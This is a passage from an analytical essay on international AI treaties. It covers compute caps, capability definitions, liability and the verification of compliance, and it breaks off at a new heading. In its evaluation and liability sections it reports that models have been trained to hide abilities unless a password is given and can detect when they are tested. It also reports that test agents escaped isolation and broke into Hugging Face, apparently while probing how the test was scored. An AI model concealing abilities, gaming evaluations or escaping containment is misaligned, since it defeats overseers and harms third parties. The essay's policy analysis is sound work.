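Under the consensus rule, Russia or any other party can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, which obliges the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties agree. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counts as supporters would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way as the original convention, which delegates adopted in 1980 without a vote. Supporters could therefore force a conference but probably could not outvote Russia there.

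Willing states could instead negotiate a separate treaty, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Campaigners would probably have more freedom in either setting. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia warned at the opening of the September talks that its consent to the rules of procedure would lapse if non-governmental groups accused states.

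Some governments that want negotiations are reluctant to leave the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea wants all the major states in the process. Russia, which can block decisions in the CCW, calls other forums counterproductive.

A separate treaty would give its members common rules and could be ready much sooner. It would restrain Russia and the United States less than the mine ban may have, because that ban's influence on non-members depended on people being able to see who used mines. A government outside an autonomous-weapons treaty could say that a soldier had approved every strike, and other states could seldom prove otherwise.

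## Defining a banned AI capability and who would be liable, 2023–2026

An autonomous weapon is at least a weapon. Proposals to ban an AI capability deal with software that may also write letters or schedule deliveries, and that may gain new abilities after its makers release it. Drafters can choose among five kinds of wording:

- a ban on systems designed for a forbidden task, like the 1995 rule on blinding lasers;
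- a general purpose criterion, like those in the biological and chemical weapons conventions;
- a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model;
- a limit based on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do;
- a ban on research that would produce the capability.

Treaty wording that depends on intent works poorly for general-purpose AI models. Companies design these models for almost any task involving text or code, so a ban on models "specifically designed" for one harmful task would seldom cover them. A general purpose criterion would apply, but it works in the Biological Weapons Convention partly because quantities can reveal a purpose, as Iraq's 39 tonnes of bacterial nutrients did. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the number of copies someone keeps is poor evidence of their purpose.

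### Two treaty drafts

Two published drafts rely mainly on compute limits. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, also bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name. He defines human-level AI as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and superintelligence as better than human performance in most or all domains. The draft has no test for either, so two governments could accept both definitions and still disagree about whether a particular model meets them. In practice, the treaty would restrict AI mainly through its compute limits.

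The other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

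| | Miotti, 2023 | MIRI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of older models banned above | no separate limit | 10²³ FLOP |
| Regulation or monitoring above | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Older models over the limit | possession and use banned | use allowed |
| What counts as one operation | 32-bit operations | 16-bit equivalent or total operations, whichever is higher |
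| Who can change the limits | yearly conference, later an agency | technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

The counting rule matters because developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Under Miotti's text, a company could argue that those operations do not count, but the MIRI text rules out that argument.

The drafts also treat existing models differently. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Miotti's draft would have made it unlawful to possess any of them. Developers had published many of these models for download. Scher and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop people using them, so their draft would ban only new training and large modifications.

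Under MIRI's draft treaty, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation from the treaty's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption avoids the need to test whether an AI system can destroy humanity, which nobody could do safely. An accusing state would only have to show that a training run was too large and unauthorised, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention it has to show that a stock of anthrax has no peaceful justification.

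Under the presumption, even a company that trained an oversized weather model without permission would count as pursuing superintelligence, and the draft has no procedure for proving otherwise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, allows states to sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty. States could use the presumption to prove that aim, but the force would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

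### Why a compute limit ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and efficiency triples every year. After three years, training an equally capable model would take 1/27 of the compute, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is far below the limit in both drafts. A little over a year later, the compute needed would fall below 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft requires no report.

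MIRI's draft also leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips (a common AI processor) unmonitored. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 such chips takes about two years, which makes cheating impractical. But if efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same result would take 27 days.

The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts it between two and six. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of six, but its results range from one, meaning no improvement, to 50.

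| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 times | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Barnett, high end | 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The method used by Ho and colleagues shows why the estimates vary so much. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then used families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and attributed any further improvement in leading models to efficiency. They estimated a fourfold efficiency gain per year using one family and a twentyfold gain using another, and could not explain the difference.

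A treaty also has to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed dangerous level of capability, which is not the figure researchers usually want. That amount may fall faster than the compute needed for progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5 times over the period it covers, while the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability, so a single compute limit would let the most skilled company build a far more capable model than its rivals could. The study uses only a few benchmarks and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

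Algorithmic progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it measured to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains also depend on scale. A decade of new methods may have reduced the computing power needed for very small training runs by only a factor of 20, compared with thousands for large ones. This makes small hidden computers somewhat less worrying, but a single discovery could still make a limit obsolete between two yearly reviews.

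AI systems that do AI research could speed up AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing hardware and no extra human researchers. Progress did so in 49 per cent of the simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, which a treaty would impose, so the 49 per cent figure does not predict what would happen under a ban. It does suggest that drafters should not assume AI will keep progressing at its past rate.

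Both drafts allow the limits to be lowered. The parties to Miotti's draft would review them at least once a year. In an emergency, the head of the technical body in MIRI's draft could lower them immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower would require the consent of both the United States and China. Each reduction would subject more universities and small companies to the limits, which might eventually cover ordinary home computers.

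### Restricting research

MIRI proposes restricting the research that would make the limits outdated. The restrictions in the website version cover research into better methods for training leading models, training spread over scattered computers, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and improvements in AI chips. Each state would have to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing banned research, and could not itself support it, for instance by funding, teaching or publishing it.

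A compute limit alone would not stop this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need a lot of compute to learn which are worth using.

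The research ban's definition of training methods excludes techniques that do not change the model itself, such as better prompts, although these can make a model more capable. The ban could still cover almost any improvement in the methods for training leading models, and an international office could change the forbidden categories. A researcher facing prison would need much more certainty about what the ban forbids.

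### What an evaluation can prove

A limit on the capability itself would not become outdated in this way, because the ability to make a nerve agent is dangerous however little compute was used to train the model. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so testers have to wait until the model exists. That may be too late, because no state could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Barnett points out that the largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

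Evaluations also give stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into 40 of 100 test computers, it clearly has the ability, but if it breaks into none, testers know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. Ho and colleagues warn that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software that lets a model use tools, and the compute available while it runs. The same model might succeed a year later if someone writes better software, lets it work longer or gives it extra training in break-ins. Models can also conceal abilities. Researchers have trained some to perform badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password.

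To prove that a capability is absent, testers would have to show that no prompt, tool or modification could produce it, including those not yet invented. A treaty could still let a positive test result trigger the ban without accepting a negative result as proof of compliance. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, quantities below the reporting threshold are exempt from routine reporting but still subject to the ban. Outsiders would have to run the tests, because a company that stands to lose its product has a reason not to test thoroughly.

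### One ban in four drafts

Three cases can test a hypothetical treaty banning AI systems that break into computers without authorisation. A bank attacks its own network with an AI tool to find weaknesses. A company sells a general-purpose model that writes code and could also help an intruder. A laboratory tests an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) on an isolated network, but the agent gets out and enters a stranger's server.

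The ban could follow any of four earlier models:

- Design: "It is prohibited to develop, transfer or use an AI system specifically designed, as one of its functions, to enter computers without their owners' authorisation."
- Purpose: "It is prohibited to develop, keep or use an AI system able to enter computers, except for defence, research or testing that the owners have authorised."
- Threshold: "It is prohibited to develop, keep or use an AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or that enters more than five of the 100 computers in the agreed test."
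- Exclusion: "It is prohibited to develop, keep or use an AI system able to enter computers, unless it can act only on a list of computers whose owners have consented, cannot alter the list, and keeps a log that it cannot change."

| | Security-testing tool | General-purpose model | Agent that exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | lawful | lawful | lawful |
| Purpose | lawful | lawful for most holders | lawful to keep; the break-in is disputable |
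| Threshold | banned if it is good at its job | banned if large, even if harmless | depends on its size and score |
| Exclusion | lawful if it has all the features | banned in most cases | banned even before it escapes |

The design draft is the easiest to evade. The bank's tool would work just as well against a stranger's network, so a criminal supplier could sell the same program and call it a testing tool. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime similarly covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime and leaves authorised testing lawful. That rule works tolerably well when a person chooses the target, but the design draft does not cover the agent, because nobody designed it to attack strangers.

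The purpose draft suits the bank, but a company with millions of customers cannot know how each of them intends to use its model. It is also unclear how the draft would apply to the agent. The server's owner did not authorise the break-in, but the laboratory could argue that it never "used" the agent against that server.

The threshold draft is clear but uses the wrong criterion. The bank would lose a useful defence because the tool is effective, while a large model that fails every break-in test would still be illegal. The agent's status would be the same even if it had never left the laboratory.

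The exclusion draft deals best with the agent. The agent could act outside its list, so it lacked a required feature, and the laboratory was in breach before anything went wrong. But a chatbot that writes code has no list of consenting owners, so the draft would ban most general-purpose models. The words "can act only" also require someone to prove that a capability is absent. If the draft required only a control mechanism, a badly made one would satisfy it, just as a badly made self-destruct device satisfies the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

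A workable treaty would probably need to combine these. The purpose test could define the offence, thresholds could determine which developers must report, and the exclusion rules could apply only to agents that developers allow to attack computers. The treaty would also need to require whoever runs an agent to keep it from breaking into other people's computers.

### Who is guilty

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

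A court cannot imprison the agents, and the Harvard Sussex draft would punish only people who act "knowingly", meaning that they understand what they are doing. If no employee ordered or expected the attack, an engineer who started the test did not knowingly break in, because the engineer knew that the agents would attack computers but not that they would attack Hugging Face's. A manager who discovered the attack and let it continue would have acted knowingly from then on.

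Criminal law could use a lower standard, such as recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. In early July, an engineer might have said that the isolation seemed secure, but that defence has been much harder to make since the Hugging Face attack became public.

A law could require developers to cut test systems off from the internet, keep logs outside the agents' reach, have someone ready to stop a test, and report an escape within a day. A prosecutor would then only have to show that the company had failed to do one of these things, without proving a guilty mind. But a company could meet every listed duty and still suffer an escape that the drafters had not foreseen.

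Strict liability would cover that case, because the company would have to pay for the damage even if it had taken every precaution. States accepted this rule for satellites in a 1972 treaty, which makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault. In a case like Hugging Face's, the victim would need to show only whose agents had caused the loss. This seems the fairest rule for ordinary damage, because the developer chose to run the test and the victim had no say. It is much weaker against a catastrophe, which could cost more than any company owns. A prison sentence without proof of fault would also be hard to justify.

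MIRI's proposals focus on researchers. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require each state to penalise restricted research severely enough to deter it. A note to the draft suggests that states could extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at humanity's expense. Scher thinks penalties could include prison, and guesses that criminalisation would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

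The presumption in MIRI's draft should not apply in these criminal trials. It is a tolerable shortcut between governments, which can ask for permission before training a model, but it would let a court convict a careless engineer of seeking superintelligence without any evidence of intent.

Companies could also avoid national penalties by moving abroad. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce warns that a company could develop a forbidden system in one country and profit from it in another. Since private companies do most AI development, he argues that treaty drafters should study the International Criminal Court as well as the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. He recommends the court's principle of complementarity, under which it acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to act, and its rules obliging states to help with evidence and arrests. Those rules would be useful when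 the data centre, the developers and the company are in different countries.

Pearce recognises the limits of the comparison. The court tries individuals rather than companies, for crimes far more serious than training a model that is too large, and states are unlikely to give it this role. The United States and China, which lead in AI development, have not joined it. The rules on cooperation are worth copying, but a new international court is unlikely. A duty to extradite or prosecute, like the one in the Harvard Sussex draft, would close much of the same gap through national courts.

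### Commitments that already exist

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower limit, affirming in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement, not a treaty. It does not define control, and it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. An official who had two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might count as in control. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make this decision, so the promise required them to give up little.

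The European Union's AI Act goes further and is binding law. Since February 2025 it has prohibited practices including some kinds of social scoring and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The ban applies to selling a system, putting it into service and using it, so it does not cover research before a system reaches the market. The maximum fine is €35 million, the figure Pearce cites, or for large companies 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

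The rule on harmful manipulation avoids an old mistake by applying whether distorting people's behaviour is a system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot escape it by claiming the system was designed for something else. Another rule forbids predicting, based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. It has the same weakness as the 1899 gas declaration, because a police force may be able to avoid it by adding other evidence.

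The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An army may therefore use AI to infer its soldiers' emotions for purely military purposes, although the Act generally bans companies from doing this to their workers. The early weapons bans, by contrast, applied only in war.

### The cost to useful work

The main objection to capability bans is that they would stop beneficial work as well as dangerous work. A more capable general model might help find drugs or repair faulty software, and nobody can list all its beneficial uses in advance. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up some benefits, and write that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

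They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. They also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. It is hard to see what ordinary benefit could outweigh a risk that high, but someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably decide differently, especially as the halt might last for decades.

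The exemptions are weaker than they sound. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets factories make most toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, because inspectors can follow a chemical from the reactor to the customer. But a general AI model trained for medicine might also be good at designing weapons or better AI, so its stated purpose offers little protection. Under MIRI's draft, even a medium-sized training run normally needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either government could delay a medical project in the other's country. A ban on a single act, such as breaking into computers, would have little effect on medicine, but it would not prevent the superintelligence that worries MIRI.

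## Checking compliance with an AI ban, 2023–2026

To train a forbidden AI model, a state would need large numbers of specialised chips, a data centre to house them, a lot of electricity and skilled staff. Other states could look for these by following chips from the factory to the buyer, searching satellite images for cooling equipment, measuring a data centre's power use, sampling the traffic between its chips, questioning its staff and reading its records. The finished model is much harder to find because it is a file that fits on a portable drive, so most proposals for verifying an AI treaty focus on the hardware.

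Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American think tank RAND, list four things that inspectors would have to establish:

- developers trained and ran their declared models in the way they say;
- those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large job;
- there are no large hidden data centres.

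A cheat has to evade only one of these checks. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. Cheats will build hidden data centres, so inspectors will catch about one cheat in five.

### How many chips, for how long

Both published treaty drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, but sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run because it spends part of its time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip would take 2.5 billion seconds to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 29,000 chip-days. The last column below assumes that training methods become three times as efficient every year for three years.

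| H100 chips | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for an equally capable model three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, because developers cannot spread a small job efficiently over any number of chips.

This arithmetic explains why MIRI would forbid groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so many companies and universities could own that many without inspections. A violator using 16 would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about two years with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. A 2023 American executive order set a much higher threshold. It required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, which could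 finish the same run in an afternoon. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

The 16-chip limit helps enforce only the higher of the two training thresholds in MIRI's draft. The draft requires approval for training above the lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, but 16 chips can reach that in 18 days without being monitored.

Distributed training weakens the limit further. A developer could link 63 groups of 16 chips over the internet, each small enough to escape monitoring, and finish a forbidden run on the combined 1,008 chips in about a month, or two months if slow connections halved its speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the sites exchanged updates only once every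 38 minutes, which left little traffic to notice. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the leading models. The developer would also still have to acquire 1,008 chips, for roughly $30 million, so a treaty could partly close the gap by limiting the total number of unmonitored chips one owner may hold.

More efficient training is harder to deal with. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using a broad set of capability evaluations to decide when to lower the compute limit. If a new model matched an old one's scores with a third of the compute, the limit would fall accordingly. But the limit on cluster size would have to fall too. If efficiency rose 27-fold, the treaty would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to less than one to keep a cheat waiting five years. Baker and colleagues accept that no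 treaty could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

### Finding a data centre

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling roughly doubles that. A site with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 140 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from satellites, infrared cameras or the electricity company. A site with 1,000 chips needs 1.4 megawatts, which a factory or an ordinary office data centre could plausibly use. Sixteen chips need about as much power as ten electric kettles.

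Power use is also weak evidence of what a computer is being used for, because climate models and drug simulations can keep it just as busy as AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm, although inspectors would need that figure before accusing anyone.

Tracking the chips themselves is more promising. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, so inspectors could give each new chip an identity number and record who owned it in a register until it was destroyed. They could visit a random sample of owners to check that the chips were still there. The main gap is chips sold before the register began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

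A chip could also help verify its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, unless someone has copied the key. Researchers cited by Ansari think a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. This method would show that a chip had left its declared country, but not that someone had moved it within a city.

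Very large data centres are the easiest part of an AI ban to verify, and existing tools can find most of them. But a determined government could probably hide 1,000 older chips, enough to exceed the limit in both treaty drafts within a month.

### What a known data centre is doing

After inspectors find a data centre, they still have to learn what it computes. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and think each could eventually detect every kind of violation.

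| Layer | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | which code and data each chip used | exploit a flaw or build in a back door | features exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Taps on the network between chips | traffic that does not fit the declared work | encrypt or disguise the traffic | needs new devices and software |
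| Power and other physical sensors, plus reruns of declared training | undeclared work and invented records | keep the violation within the margin of error, or forge records | several technical problems unsolved |
| Whistle-blowers | anything the staff know | use a small, loyal team | could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | inconsistent accounts | rehearse the answers | could start soon |
| National intelligence | anything spies can learn | counter-intelligence | agencies already exist |

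Security features in the chips would give the most exact evidence. A chip with "secure boot" starts only if its firmware is approved. That firmware could record every job and sign the record with a key that the owner cannot read or change. The owner could then show an inspector that a particular model was trained with particular code and data.

However, the chip's owner would have years of unsupervised access to it. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. If inspectors found a flaw in the hardware, they might have to replace the chips, which would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s. American and Chinese inspectors would also each have to trust chips that the other country had designed and made.

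Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can build them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared job should produce. Inspectors could see all the traffic only if manufacturers redesigned the parts around the chip. Encrypting the traffic is normally good practice, but it makes the tap useless unless the owner shares the key.

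Inspectors can use power sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, then subtract the declared jobs. Any large remainder needs explaining. An operator could cheat by declaring a genuine training run but saying it took 40 days instead of 30, then using the other ten for something forbidden. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how long the declared run should have taken. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 per cent in the estimate could also hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough for one forbidden run every month.

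Inspectors could check the declared jobs by repeating parts of them. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks an interval, starts from the saved copy, trains on the same data and checks whether the result is close to the next copy. If the developer has faked 100 of 1,000 intervals, inspectors who repeat 20 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one fake, using only 2 per cent of the original compute. If the developer has faked a single interval, perhaps to hide some training on forbidden data, the chance is 2 per cent. Researchers have also found ways to forge saved copies without doing the training, so inspectors would need further tests.

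Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect violations that use thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in the treaty drafts. The system could therefore miss such a run even if it worked as intended.

### Protecting secrets

A developer's most valuable secret is its model, and a state will not let a rival's inspectors copy it. One solution is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the computers and make sure nobody tampers with them. The developer's government controls the room, searches people as they leave and limits what information goes out. The developer brings in its model, the computers run the agreed tests, and the only output is "pass" or "fail". That result is one bit, while a large model may take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so the inspectors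 would learn almost nothing else about the model.

A one-bit answer is not much help in an investigation. If the answer is "fail", a human inspector will want to know why, and each further question reveals a little more information. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do this follow-up work, because the parties could wipe the systems' memories afterwards, but both governments would then have to trust the AI auditor.

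Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets several parties process encrypted data without seeing each other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot safety evaluation with the AI company Anthropic. The pilot is encouraging, but Anthropic wanted it to succeed. Technology used to verify a treaty would have to withstand a government trying to defeat it.

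### Ready tools and missing ones

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use. Physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records and export controls are available now. Researchers still need years to develop several of the tools a treaty needs most, including cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model and meters that count a chip's operations. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic falls in between. It has reached 95 per cent accuracy when data centres cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

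Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years later, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In that time, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would give governments less power to insist on meters.

Ansari also argues that the chips only need to show signs of tampering that an inspector could find in a random sample, much as seals do on nuclear equipment. They do not have to be tamper-proof, because a state with a specialised laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits but cannot plausibly do so thousands of times. This standard is sensible for chips already in use, but it does not help if a state alters the design before production, since every chip in the sample would then have the same flaw and look normal.

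### The staff

OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret if employees had a safe way to report it. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants from authoritarian countries would also need asylum for themselves and their families.

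Baker and colleagues count whistle-blowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers, but a project staffed by a small group of loyal, closely watched people could defeat all three at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet ran for many years before Pasechnik defected. Automation may make secrecy easier, because a project needs fewer people who could reveal it if AI systems write most of the code.

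Even so, these methods are the only ones that need no new technology, and they make it riskier to evade the other methods. A state that wanted to weaken the security features in its chips would need engineers to alter the design, and any of those engineers might report it.

### Abilities and research

Verifying what a model can do is harder than verifying how much compute went into it, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. An inspector must also confirm that the developer has submitted the model it actually uses, which requires reliable records from the chips. Testing the developer's public chatbot would not be enough, because the developer might recognise the inspector's questions and send them to a safer model, or might keep its most capable system for internal use.

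Evaluations could still help detect violations of a treaty that froze both training compute and research. Scher points out that models should stop improving under such a treaty, so an unexplained jump in test scores would suggest that someone had broken it. He treats such a jump only as a reason to investigate, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Research is the hardest thing to check, because many useful experiments need fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

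Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban. Some would place inspectors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. Others would have AI systems read all of a company's code, or require researchers to register their plans and submit papers for review before publication. He also includes lie detectors, although he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

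One of Scher's more promising ideas is to block the use of secret research results rather than the research itself. A hidden team may discover a better training method with a few chips, but it needs many more to build a powerful model. The largest clusters would be under observation, so inspectors could examine the code for every training run there and stop any that used an unfamiliar method. The team could then use its discovery only in a secret data centre, which is why Scher considers such centres the most serious problem, especially if AI systems become able to do the research without human experts.

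A government could easily abuse these powers, because software that searches researchers' code and messages for forbidden AI work could also search for political dissent. Scher acknowledges the danger of repression and is unsure whether states could verify a research ban at all. This doubt seems justified for small secret projects, because the work needs so few chips. A ban would be more effective against large companies, which have many employees and publish or sell what they make.

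### How far the older comparisons go

Drawing on nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of the 2025 RAND paper, thought in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could, with enough preparation, become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties had been. The RAND paper also gives a hopeful view of the long run, but in its assessment states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

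Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, are more doubtful about the comparison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They note that INF inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which carried a different warhead. Trained experts on both sides could check the readings against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody can yet examine an AI model and predict with similar confidence what harm it might do.

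In 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI development, the work needs less visible infrastructure, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

The objection about measurement holds for a model's abilities but not for hardware. Inspectors can count chips and measure power, and two rival experts should get the same results. A treaty limited to large data centres could therefore borrow a good deal from nuclear inspection, including sealed cameras and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, though a treaty banning dangerous abilities could borrow much less.

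The bookkeeping is closer to that of chemical inspection, since inspectors at a thiodiglycol plant also look for material that the declared output cannot account for. But a plant has to buy more thiodiglycol after turning its supply into mustard gas, while a chip can start another forbidden run the same day it finishes one. Destroying the forbidden model would not undo the breach either, because copies could survive.

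Formal inspection powers may also go unused, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's provision for challenge inspections has. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own inspectors. The United States and China could gather such intelligence on each other, but most other parties to an AI treaty would have to rely on what those two chose to share.

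### Responding to a breach

If power readings suggested that a data centre did 5 per cent more work than its owner declared, the cause could be a secret training run, a faulty sensor or a badly written program. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of the cluster and partial penalties. Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation.

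The early steps of an inquiry may take too long. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, while 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. An AI treaty would need to include a right to stop the suspect chips during the inquiry. Without that right, inspectors might establish a breach only after the developer had copied the model and moved it elsewhere.

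It may also be unclear who is responsible. A company could rent chips in another country and lie to their owner about its work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations that they could reasonably have noticed. A government would then have some evidence of good faith if it promptly reported its own company, and would look complicit if it didn't.

Options for responding to a serious breach include sanctions, export controls, resuming the banned work and, at the extreme, cyberattacks or bombing. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports cases of nuclear non-compliance to the UN Security Council. This arrangement would work badly for AI because the United States and China, the two leading developers, could each veto any measure against it.

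Chips that enforce the treaty automatically would avoid the need for a vote. In one design described by Ansari, a chip needs a regularly renewed digital licence and slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the licence expires. Inspectors could stop a violation by withholding the licence. But whoever controlled the licences could also shut down another country's hospitals and banks if these ran on the same chips. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that danger, though nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The requirement would also bring back the political deadlock that the chips were supposed to avoid.

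### Leaving an AI agreement

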